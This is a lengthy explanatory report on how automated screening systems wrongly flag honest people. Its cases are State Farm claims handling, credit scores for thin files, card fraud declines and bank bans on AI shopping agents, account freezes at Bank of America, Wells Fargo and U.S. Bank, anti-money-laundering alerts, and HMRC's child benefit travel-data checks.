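The gap in paperwork is the most convincing because, according to the complaint, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is under 1%, compared with under 5% for payment times and under 10% for interactions. Wynn's own claim allows a closer comparison, because a storm in March 2022 tore the roof covering off both her townhouse and the one next door, which belonged to a white State Farm customer. Her claim took about three months longer than her neighbour's and required more documents and inspections, according to the complaint.

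State Farm (2023) asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the survey's categories arbitrary and objected that nothing indicated the survey had controlled for any variable except race. It also said that the plaintiffs had not identified an algorithm or explained how it was biased, and argued that federal law leaves states to regulate claims handling. A spokesperson quoted by Carrier Management, a trade publication, said that the suit "does not reflect the values we hold at State Farm".

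The objections to the survey are partly valid. It measured delay and paperwork, not flags, and these could also depend on the type of damage or the age of the house. Any gap left after adjusting for those factors could still come from the judgement of human claims handlers. The survey therefore doesn't support the complaint's claim that the software is the only plausible cause. Wynn's comparison holds the storm and the building roughly constant, but it covers only one pair of claims.

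The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), issued in September by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, dismissed the claims under two provisions of the Fair Housing Act and allowed the claim under a third to proceed. At that stage the judge had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asked only whether the disparity was plausible, so the ruling does not establish that State Farm discriminated.

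The docket published with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* shows how little the two sides had established by February 2024. A magistrate judge wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He ordered the parties to identify the tools first. The same court's *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025) records that in January 2025 another magistrate judge granted State Farm a protective order and refused most of the plaintiffs' request for further evidence. As of 19 February 2026 the parties were still exchanging evidence, and the court had not certified the case as a class action.

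### Thin files

Lenders can distrust people just because their credit records contain so little. A credit history with few accounts or few years in it is called a thin file. Young adults, recent immigrants and people who avoid borrowing often have one.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested whether credit scores are less accurate for some groups than others. They linked anonymised TransUnion credit records for 50 million Americans, covering 2009 to 2017, to property records and a marketing database. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income. They then checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted which mortgage applicants would default on a debt in the next two years.

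To do this they needed outcomes for people whom lenders had refused a mortgage. Credit analysts use the term "reject inference" for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest approach is to leave out these applicants and judge the score on approved borrowers alone, which is misleading because lenders do not approve people at random. Another is to train a model on approved borrowers and use it to predict how refused applicants would have repaid. In the example of the employers' letters, that method would predict 18 defaults among the 450 refused applicants, when the true number is 45.

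Blattner and Nelson instead looked at the refused applicants' other debts. More than 90% of all applicants had at least one loan or credit card on file, so the researchers could see whether someone who was refused a mortgage later fell behind on a car loan. They counted only payments at least 90 days late, because a single missed card payment captures most people who would default on a mortgage but also many who would not.

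They also built a statistical model of lending around a natural experiment. American regulators periodically examine how well banks serve their local communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The extra borrowers approved then show how people near the cutoff for a loan repay.

Both methods have limits. The first can mislead because a person may keep up with a car loan and still fail to pay a mortgage. It also works worst for the thinnest files, since someone with no other debt has no substitute outcome to observe. The natural experiment provides information only about applicants close to approval. A lender could get a more direct answer by approving a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, but some of those loans would lose money.

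### How much of the error comes from the data

The score's AUC, which measures how accurately it ranks people by risk, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether the gap arose because scoring companies had fitted their models mainly to white and better-off borrowers. They trained their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. Training a separate model for each group made almost no difference to the gap, and neither did reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally. Separate models help only if the same credit history means different things in different groups, and Blattner and Nelson found that it meant much the same.

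Differences in what the files contained explained much more of the accuracy gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had already defaulted and for those who had never had a mortgage, and both were more common among disadvantaged applicants. Together these differences accounted for about half of the gap. The estimates ranged from 46% to 53%, but Blattner and Nelson describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope.

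Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past default. A first default seems harder to predict for those who belong to a minority or have a low income. This may be because their earnings are less stable, but the evidence for that is only suggestive.

A noisy score can hurt a good borrower even if it is right on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender combines what the score suggests with the average for the applicant's group, and gives the score less weight when it is less reliable. With a single score the calculation is:

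estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance of true creditworthiness / (variance of true creditworthiness + variance of the noise)

Suppose true creditworthiness has the same average, 650, and the same standard deviation, 50, in two groups. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 30 in one group and 66 in the other, which is 2.2 times as much, the ratio Blattner and Nelson estimate between minority and other applicants. An applicant from each group scores 750, and the lender requires an estimate of true creditworthiness of at least 700.

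- With the less noisy score, w is 0.74 and the estimate is 724, so the lender approves.
- With the noisier score, w is 0.36 and the estimate is 686, so the lender refuses.

The same arithmetic helps people who score below average. A score of 550 becomes 614 in the noisy group and 576 in the other, so with a threshold of 600, an applicant who scores 550 would get a loan only in the noisy group. Noise reduces a group's approvals when lenders set the threshold above that group's average. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

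Refusals can also keep files thin. Someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one, so the lender still has little to go on the next time they apply. Blattner and Nelson suggest calling this persistence "credit score hysteresis". In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked administrative data for the American population and found that Black adults, people from low-income families and people raised in the Southeast or Appalachia already had significantly lower scores by age 25, and that the gaps lasted throughout adulthood. Refusals could help preserve these gaps, but few people have borrowed for long by 25, so much of the difference probably begins with something else.

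### Better models and other kinds of data

Blattner and Nelson conclude that more advanced prediction technology cannot solve the problem. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic. They found that their own machine-learning model was more accurate than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled poor data better. Those groups also ranked higher under the model than under the score.

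The two results conflict less than they seem to. Blattner and Nelson's models performed about as well as the commercial score, so their experiment shows that splitting or reweighting the training data does not close the gap between groups. It does not rule out that a different model could extract more information from a thin file. But no model can recover information that the file does not contain, so a lender would have to get it from other data.

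Extra data do not always narrow the accuracy gap. When Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which traditional credit bureaus often miss, the gap did not shrink. These records cover only people who have taken out payday loans, many of whom are already behind on ordinary debts.

Cash-flow data, the record of money entering and leaving a bank account, are more promising in principle because they cover people who have never borrowed. The PRAGMA models, which share a core trained on banking events, already use such records for credit scoring. A lender would have to measure accuracy and approvals separately for people with thin files, because higher accuracy across all customers would not show that they benefit. Even then, the lender would see repayment only from those it approved. Cash-flow data also bring back the entangled feature of irregular income. A fruit picker's account may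 show six months of wages and then six months without, and a model that associates such gaps with default could give her a lower score than she had without those data.

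## What happens to card payments and bank accounts that are wrongly flagged?

Having little credit history can stop someone from getting credit. Fraud controls also wrongly flag people who already have a card and money in the account. The bank may refuse a single payment or lock the whole account for weeks.

### How an honest purchase looks like theft

A thief with a stolen card has to spend quickly, before the owner notices, so warning signs include an unusually large purchase, several purchases within an hour, a shop that sells easily resold goods, or a place far from the last purchase. *A data mining approach using transaction patterns for card fraud detection* (2013) points out that an honest customer who makes an unusually large purchase will set off the same alarm. In its experiment, which used partly randomised fraud data, lowering one method's missed frauds from 82 to 18 raised its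 false alarms from 3 to 23.

Suppose a nurse moves from Leeds to Bristol. On her first Saturday, she buys a fridge, a mattress and a phone, all from shops she has never used and more than 250 kilometres from her old address. The amounts, types of shop, location and pace all fit a stolen card. A model that treats these as separate evidence will greatly overestimate the chance of fraud, because her move explains them all.

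A system can estimate how fast a cardholder travelled by dividing the distance between two purchases by the time between them. An honest customer can seem to have travelled impossibly fast if the bank records a parking payment at the company's registered address instead of at the machine's location.

### How often banks decline honest payments

The best-known estimate comes from *Overcoming False Positives* (Marchini and Van Dyke, 2015), a paper from the American research firm Javelin Strategy & Research. It reported that 15% of cardholders had had a payment declined over suspected fraud in the previous year, and that these declines totaled $118 billion. The paper relied mainly on an online survey of 3,200 Americans in November 2014. It was sponsored by Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to online merchants.

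Javelin put the cost of real card fraud at $9 billion, and Wedge and colleagues repeat its comparison with $118 billion in false declines. But the two amounts measure different things, because a shopper whose card fails can often pay another way. In their own estimate, Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of wrongly blocked payments would not go through on the same card, and that the bank would lose a 1.75% fee on those. Under these assumptions, $118 billion in false declines would cost card issuers about $1 billion.

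Merchants can lose much more than the bank from a wrongly declined payment, because they lose the sale and sometimes the customer. In Javelin's survey, 32% of cardholders who had a payment declined stopped shopping with the merchant. The bank, which sets the threshold for flagging payments, therefore bears only a small part of the cost of setting it too low.

Javelin's own estimates vary widely. Marchini (2018), in *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, estimated that 6.7% of consumers were affected in 2017, less than half the earlier figure. The first survey's margin of error was 1.65 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Either false declines became much rarer in about three years or the two studies counted different things.

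More recent surveys give higher figures but do not separate false declines from correct ones. According to American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks*, 20% of the 5,000 consumers Javelin surveyed in October 2025 had a transaction declined over suspected fraud in the previous 12 months. Payments Dive reports that a fifth of the 40,197 American consumers J.D. Power surveyed had a debit card declined because of fraud. Some of those declines must have stopped a thief, since 24% of the same respondents had experienced credit card fraud in the past year.

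In Javelin's 2025 survey, 70% of people who had experienced a decline considered such declines necessary. This overall figure can hide the views of the few people whose cards are declined repeatedly.

Vendors' estimates can be much less plausible. Crowdfund Insider's *False Declines Costing Merchants More than Fraud, Report Claims* (2025) repeats a claim by Chargebacks911, which sells help with payment disputes, that fraud filters block 75 times as much legitimate revenue as fraud. If so, only 1.3% of the money they block would be fraudulent. The estimate that one in five flagged payments is fraudulent implies four honest payments for each fraudulent one. Both estimates could be right only if the average wrongly blocked purchase were about 19 times as large as the average fraud, which is hard to believe because large amounts are themselves a warning sign of fraud.

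PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation* reports that digital wallets lead to more declines over suspicious activity than credit or debit cards do, whatever the owner's income. Wallets may attract more fraud, or banks may misjudge wallet payments more often. A survey of declines can't show which explanation is right unless it also identifies which payments were honest.

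### Purchases by AI agents

An AI shopping agent is a program that chooses products and pays for them on a customer's behalf. Criminals also use software to try stolen card numbers at online checkouts, so an automated purchase attempt could be either legitimate or fraudulent.

JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents that shop with a card number supplied by the customer, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Agents do use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, so whether a purchase goes through can depend on which card the customer gives the agent. The payment company Stripe gets agents' purchases through with one-time virtual cards, but merchants complain that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

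The restrictions extend to bank accounts. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan has barred outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. The Royal Bank of Canada has also blocked them from its online banking (PYMNTS, 2026, *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks*). A month before JPMorgan's account ban, a group of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*).

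These are blanket bans and do not depend on a risk score. If JPMorgan's card ban works as intended, it blocks every honest purchase of this kind, a false positive rate of 100%. The bans are not evidence of how often fraud models at other banks decline agents' purchases. American Banker reports that Mastercard is developing a feature that would confirm who authorised an agent and record the customer's instructions. A bank could use that information to tell a customer's agent from a thief's program.

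### Bank of America's fraud filter

Customers can usually still use the rest of their money after a payment is declined, but not after the bank freezes their account. In 2020 and 2021, Bank of America froze the accounts of unemployed people who had reported their benefits stolen.

Bank of America had contracts with 12 US states, including California, to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* (2022) describes what went wrong. It is a consent order, a settlement between the bank and a federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bank agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings.

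American law requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised payment. Until late September 2020, Bank of America's investigators could compare the location of a disputed payment with the customer's home and usual spending, look at footage from the bank's cash machines, and contact the customer. Complaints surged that summer. On 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter that checked each complaint against three indicators. If any of them applied, the bank rejected the complaint without further investigation and froze the card account.

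The filter therefore judged complaints about purchases and withdrawals, not the transactions themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025) describes one indicator that applied when a customer disputed a PIN transaction and said someone else had obtained the PIN. In practice, every complaint about a cash machine withdrawal triggered this indicator.

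A criminal who withdraws cash and then reports it stolen can leave the same record as an honest customer whose card a thief has copied, because both records show a withdrawal with the correct PIN. California's benefit cards were also easy to copy because they had only a magnetic stripe, although Bank of America had used more secure chips on its other consumer debit cards since 2014.

The indicator applied to every complaint about a cash machine, honest or not, so its likelihood ratio among those complaints was 1, and it gave the bank no information about which ones were false. The bank had stopped examining the evidence that could have helped, such as camera footage or a customer's usual location.

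The bank had reason to expect mistakes, because it acknowledged in an internal presentation that September that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of individual accounts, which it called "unmanageable" at that volume. The CFPB found that the bank used the filter alone to reject about 188,000 complaints from customers it had wrongly refused. The bank decided complaints from more than 100,000 cardholders this way. Calculating the filter's hit rate would also require the number of fraudulent complaints it correctly rejected.

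#### Reversed refunds and frozen benefits

The bank also applied the filter to complaints it had already investigated and paid. It reversed refunds for more than 11,000 complaints from Californians. Kuang Ting Chong, for example, had reported a $1,000 withdrawal in July 2020 and received a letter in September making his refund permanent. The bank froze his account on 28 September and took back the money on 4 October, which left him with a negative balance. When new benefits arrived, the bank put them towards that debt.

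A freeze blocked access to the money in the account and stopped new benefits from coming in. Letters rejecting complaints did not mention the freeze, and some customers never received any notice. Others found out when a shop refused their card. Some customers missed bills and paid late fees, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

To regain access, customers in California generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August it answered and resolved only 1% of calls. The bank had been meeting department officials, often weekly, but did not tell them about the filter before introducing it.

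Until March 2021, customers could avoid this requirement only by claiming particular hardship in a complaint that was made through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media and reached the bank's executives. The bank then replaced freezes with blocks, which customers could remove by proving their identity to the bank itself. It stopped relying on the filter in June 2021, when the injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) prohibited it from considering the filter's results in such complaints.

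The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California describes what happened to several of the people who sued:

| Customer | Amount reported stolen | Account frozen for | Time from complaint to final refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang Ting Chong | $1,000 | About a week | 143 days |
| Stephanie Moore | $1,482.13 | About a week | 144 days |
| Lindsay McClure | $1,003 | 55 days | 57 days |
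| Candace Koole | $8,760 | 77 days | 96 days |
| Azuri Moon | $1,800 | 91 days | 164 days |

The freeze periods do not include the later blocks, which lasted another 18 days for Koole and 28 for Moon. McClure was in El Cajon, 127 miles from the withdrawal in Los Angeles, when she learned of it by text message. She explained this to the bank, whose representative said a thorough investigation would take 30 to 45 business days. The letter rejecting her complaint was dated the next business day.

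These people are plaintiffs in a lawsuit, so their experiences may not be typical. All five received their final refunds after suing, which suggests the bank could reconsider individual cases when it had to, but the refunds do not show how easily it could have done so for everyone.

#### The bank's defence

In 2022 the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it $125 million. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* estimated that customers would also receive hundreds of millions of dollars in redress.

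Bank of America faced a real wave of fraud. The CFPB acknowledges that a significant number of criminals had obtained benefits and then filed false complaints to get more money. According to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, the bank argues that it has since repaid the customers who are suing, and that further payments would reward some fraudsters because nobody can reliably separate legitimate cardholders from criminals.

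If honest and false claimants really are so hard to tell apart, that is also an argument against the filter. Rejecting every complaint about a cash machine stops false claims, but it leaves each honest claimant with the loss from a theft that the law requires the bank to investigate. The bank could have delayed some refunds without cutting people off from their other benefits.

Judge Gonzalo Curiel has allowed most of the claims against Bank of America by more than 100,000 Californians to proceed to trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion*, from Altshuler Berzon, a law firm representing the plaintiffs, dates the ruling to 18 August 2026 and quotes the judge's finding that there are genuine factual questions about whether the bank acted with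 "malice or oppression".

### Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank

From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo froze accounts over suspicious deposits, according to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022). An automated system flagged suspect accounts for employees to review. If the bank then believed that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the entire account and the customer's other accounts.

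Suppose a customer has $3,000 in savings and pays in a suspicious cheque for $500. The bank could use an item-level hold, which would block only the $500 until it knew whether the cheque was good. The customer could still use her $3,000. Under Wells Fargo's usual practice, she would have lost access to the $3,000 as well, for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed her accounts and returned her money.

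More than a million customers were affected, and the bank agreed to pay them over $160 million, or roughly $160 each. Not all of these customers were wrongly flagged, since some of their deposits really were fraudulent. But correct flags could also cause unnecessary harm, because even when a cheque was bad, the bank often didn't need to freeze the customer's wages to prevent a loss.

In a press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter", but according to the order, employees reviewed the flagged accounts. A better filter would have reduced the number of mistakes. Wells Fargo could also have reduced the damage from each one by using narrower holds, as it later began to do where they were enough to prevent further fraud.

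U.S. Bank also paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards during the pandemic. It adopted new criteria for freezing accounts in the summer of 2020 and, according to the CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association*, froze the accounts of tens of thousands of people who were entitled to benefits. Customers whose accounts were frozen between August and November waited a month or longer on average to regain access.

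Much of the delay came from identity checks. The CFPB's *In the Matter of U.S. Bank National Association* (2023) describes how the bank told customers to fax an identity card, a Social Security card and a tax document. The bank rejected some copies as blurry, and customers often had to fax them again. It later introduced a phone app, but half of the submissions failed, according to the bank's data from December 2020. The bank froze some customers' accounts again after they had proved their identity. It agreed to pay $5.7 million in redress and $30 million in fines to two regulators. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended the bureau's order.

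### Money-laundering alerts and account closures

Banks also screen accounts for money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money. Monitoring software looks for patterns such as frequent cash deposits, money that leaves soon after it arrives, or transfers to countries the bank considers risky. When it finds one, it alerts an analyst, who can dismiss the alert, ask the customer for an explanation or report the customer to the authorities.

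Like fraud screening, monitoring for money laundering produces many false alerts because few accounts are involved in the crime. If one account in 2,000 is used to launder money, and a rule flags 60% of those accounts and 1% of the others, about 3% of the flagged accounts are used for laundering.

The bank will also find a money-laundering rule harder to improve than a card-fraud rule, because account holders rarely complain about laundering and the bank may never learn whether a customer it reported was guilty. If the bank trains a new model using its analysts' suspicions as labels, the model will reproduce those suspicions, including the mistaken ones.

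Repeated alerts are easy to misread. A family restaurant that takes mostly cash may trigger the same rule every month. After six months, the last five alerts add almost no evidence to the first, because all six come from the same honest habit. A bank that counts alerts without recording why analysts dismissed them can end up treating a stable business as a growing risk.

Closing the account may also be cheaper than continuing to check it. If each review costs the bank $40 and the restaurant's account earns it $200 a year, reviewing an alert every month costs $480 a year and the bank loses money on the account. The bank can close it for this reason without believing that the owner has done anything wrong. Rules against revealing that a customer has been reported to the authorities can prevent the bank from explaining what triggered the closure, so the owner may not know what evidence to offer.

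Some customers are more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. A migrant who supports her parents abroad makes regular foreign transfers, and a charity working in a war zone has to send money there. Banks also check customers' names against sanctions lists. Muslim customers whose names resemble those on a list can face repeated false matches, especially when the software allows for different spellings of Arabic names. These are reasons to expect unequal treatment, but measuring it would require comparing account closures among customers with similar accounts and checking how many of those closures followed real wrongdoing.

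Banks say that regulators can punish them for the crime they miss, while they usually lose only one customer when they wrongly close an account. They also have little time to act. Criminals often move stolen money through the account of a "money mule", someone who passes it on, sometimes without knowing where it came from. In Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Survey* (2026), institutions reported often learning about a mule account only after the money had gone.

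This is a good argument for briefly holding a suspicious transfer while someone checks it, but a much weaker one for closing the restaurant's account after six months of alerts, since by then the bank has had plenty of time to ask where the cash comes from.

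## What happened when Britain checked child benefit claims against travel records?

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Between August and October 2025, it stopped payments to 23,794 families because airline records suggested that a parent had left the country and not come back. It asked the families about their circumstances only after stopping their payments, although it has more time than a bank to ask questions before it acts. About six in ten turned out to be entitled to the money.

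### Why HMRC used airline records

Child benefit claimants generally have to live in the UK, but once a claim has started HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving the money for years. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reports in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC originally estimated the annual loss from such cases at £10 million to £30 million. All fraud and error in child benefit cost about £270 million in 2024-25.

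In 2021 HMRC began discussing travel data with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders. The Home Office warned that its data could not establish where someone lived and could only be a starting point for enquiries. The data come mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they show who planned to travel. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the systems the Home Office uses to share data do not hold its records of people arriving.

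A passenger who cancels at the last minute can appear to have left the country. Because HMRC at first used only flight data, someone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear never to have returned. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes two mothers who lost their payments over flights they never took. One stayed behind because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and the other was in intensive care with sepsis.

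The Home Office flagged claimants who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) notes that eight weeks abroad is normally enough to end entitlement. Both fraud and ordinary behaviour can involve a long absence, but most of the mistakes that claimants described to journalists were data errors showing long absences that had never happened.

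### What changed after the pilot

The law that allowed HMRC and the Home Office to share data required a pilot first. In 2024 HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 of these for reasons such as a government posting abroad. Experienced staff then searched payroll records for signs that the others were still working in the UK. This check cleared 527 people, 12% of all the matches, before HMRC had contacted them or changed their payments. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656.

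| Step | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period searched for absences | 12 months | Five years |
| Payroll check | Before any enquiry | After payments had stopped |
| Child benefit payments | Stopped when the enquiry opened | Stopped when the enquiry opened |
| Form for travellers to the European Economic Area | 14 questions | 73 questions |

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people experienced in investigating tax credits. When their arrival was delayed, it used temporary staff instead and decided that the payroll check required too much judgement for them. It moved the check to the end of the process, by which time a claimant would already have lost some payments. HMRC at first left this out of its account. Its November 2025 letter to Parliament, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), presented the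 removal of the check as a way to streamline the process.

The check was harder than it needed to be. In late October HMRC trained the new staff to do a simpler version, which had cleared 5,327 people by mid-November.

The change from 12 months to five years was unplanned, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the Home Office was matching about the same proportion of claimants as before. Under the longer period, a single unrecorded return could count against a family years later. Simon Pilbrow, from Staines-upon-Thames, flew from Heathrow to Vienna with his family for five days in 2023 and returned to the same airport. Two years later HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his child benefit, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. Pilbrow works at Tesco, so a payroll check would probably have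 cleared him. The longer period also brought in claims for children who had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

HMRC had a more reasonable motive for the new form. Some people who move to a European country keep their right to child benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. But HMRC sent the resulting 14-page letter to everyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area, including British families back from a week's holiday. It had not tested the letter or consulted its own customer service specialists. HMRC could not say how many people received it, but believes they were the majority.

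HMRC had also stopped payments at once in the pilot. An internal report obtained by The Detail argued that suspending payments protected public money and prompted people to get in touch. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not an automated system, made each decision to suspend a payment. But with the payroll check gone, those staff had little except the travel record on which to base their decisions.

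#### Who approved the changes

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the payroll check and lengthen the form. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes. A cross-government board had reviewed the pilot's results and recommended a wider rollout, but its remit covered data sharing, not what HMRC did with the matches. HMRC did not tell the board about its planned changes, so the board relied on results from a process with an upfront payroll check while HMRC was preparing to run one without it.

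In its equality assessment, HMRC had recognised that some eligible people would have their payments stopped. It estimated that they would be less than 1% of recipients and would face a "small additional administrational burden". The percentage was correct, because even 14,000 families are only about 0.2% of those who receive child benefit. But it did not show how many of the people whose payments HMRC stopped would be eligible, or how hard it would be for them to prove it.

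### How often the matches were right

The National Audit Office compared the outcomes of the pilot and the rollout as they stood in April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

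HMRC gives the pilot's hit rate as 61%, which is the 2,245 ineligible claimants divided by the 3,656 enquiries it opened. The rate in the table is 54%, because it is based on all 4,183 matches investigated, including 527 people whom the payroll check cleared before any enquiry was opened. Only the 54% can be compared with the rollout's 38%, because in the rollout HMRC opened enquiries into everyone before it checked the payroll.

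Moving the payroll check does not by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people it cleared. The people it cleared in the pilot never heard from HMRC, but 5,327 of those it cleared in the rollout temporarily lost their payments. If HMRC had run even the simpler check first, it would have opened about 18,500 enquiries, 49% of them into ineligible claimants.

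HMRC attributes the lower hit rate to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made it easier to pass, so HMRC may have cleared some people who were ineligible. HMRC may also have wrongly ended some eligible people's claims, because it ended the claims of people who did not reply. Its figures do not separate them from people who turned out to live abroad. Someone who has emigrated may never see the letter, so not replying is some evidence of living abroad, but an overwhelmed parent may also fail to answer a 73-question form.

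The pilot shows how much such cases can matter. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* listed 933 of the 3,656 people as eligible, which meant a hit rate (the share found ineligible) of nearly three-quarters. The number eligible later rose to 1,411, which lowered the hit rate to 61%. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal. HMRC had used the pilot's high hit rate to justify suspending payments immediately.

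Interim figures from the rollout were misleading in the opposite way, because HMRC could confirm quickly that someone was eligible but needed months to decide that someone was ineligible. The ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December 2025 to 41% in February 2026, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026). In January HMRC also overstated the number of people it had cleared, at 17,048, because it mistakenly included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). By 27 July 2026 HMRC had found about 14,400 people eligible and 9,300 ineligible, so 39% were ineligible.

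The rollout's hit rate of 39% was far better than chance. HMRC found 2,245 ineligible people in the pilot's random sample of 200,000, or 1.1%, so a claimant matched in the rollout was about 35 times as likely to be ineligible as one picked at random. The true multiple is lower, because HMRC did not investigate the claimants who didn't match, and some of them must have been ineligible too. Even if counting them doubled the number of ineligible people in the sample, the multiple would still be more than 17. Most of the people flagged were nonetheless eligible, because nearly all claimants are. In the pilot, only about 1% of eligible claimants matched, but they made up 46% of the matches that HMRC investigated.

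### Families who came home through Dublin

The errors first came to light in Northern Ireland. Dublin Airport is the busiest on the island, and a bus from there to Belfast takes under two hours and costs about £10. The land border has no passport checks, so a family that flies out of Belfast and returns through Dublin leaves a record of its departure but not of its return.

One Belfast mother, whom The Detail calls Maria, flew to Italy for a short break in May 2025 and came back this way. HMRC wrote to say it had "no record of your return" and asked for three months of bank statements, hospital records and a letter from her child's school. Dáire Hughes, the MP for Newry and Armagh, was representing 14 families in a similar position.

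The Detail reported in March 2026 that HMRC had corrected its count of Northern Ireland cases from 346 to about 800. Marks gives the final count as 826 enquiries, of which 744 concerned eligible people. The hit rate there was 10%, against about 40% in the rest of the UK. Northern Ireland accounted for 3.5% of all enquiries, so the national hit rate would have barely changed if every family there had been eligible.

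HMRC knew before the rollout that the data on travel between Britain, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland had gaps. It could also have found the problem by comparing hit rates by region during August, when it was opening only a few hundred enquiries a week. Instead it increased enquiries to more than 5,000 a week by October. It recognised that something was wrong only in the middle of that month, as calls from claimants multiplied and journalists and MPs began asking questions.

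### The savings and the harm

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The shortfall was partly because HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. The estimate works out at about £6,300 for each ineligible claimant, or more than three years of the average family's child benefit, so it depends on how long those people would otherwise have kept claiming.

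The harm is harder to measure in money. HMRC backdated payments to people it found eligible, but they had to manage without the money while they waited, and some described distress at having to provide medical records and bank statements. HMRC had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but it could not calculate the average family's wait. It handled more than 22,500 calls about the exercise between August 2025 and February 2026.

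By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63. HMRC cites this and the low number of complaints as signs that the effect on claimants was limited. But the compensation total is a poor measure of what happened to some 14,000 families, because people had to ask for compensation and show that they had suffered financial loss or distress. A parent who has just spent weeks proving where she lives may not want to start another claim over a late payment.

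HMRC could have kept most of the savings if it had waited for claimants to reply before stopping their payments. The average family receives about £160 a month, so paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for an extra month would have cost about £1.5 million, some of which HMRC could have tried to recover. A hit rate of 39% was a good reason to write to claimants, but suspending payments before they replied also stopped the money of the other 61%.

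### The restart in 2026

HMRC resumed opening enquiries in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first. People then have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it ends the claim. The basic form has 15 questions. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data, and HMRC removes cases in which the child was born after the supposed absence. HMRC started with 50 new cases a week, each checked by a separate team, and increased this to 100 a week in late April.

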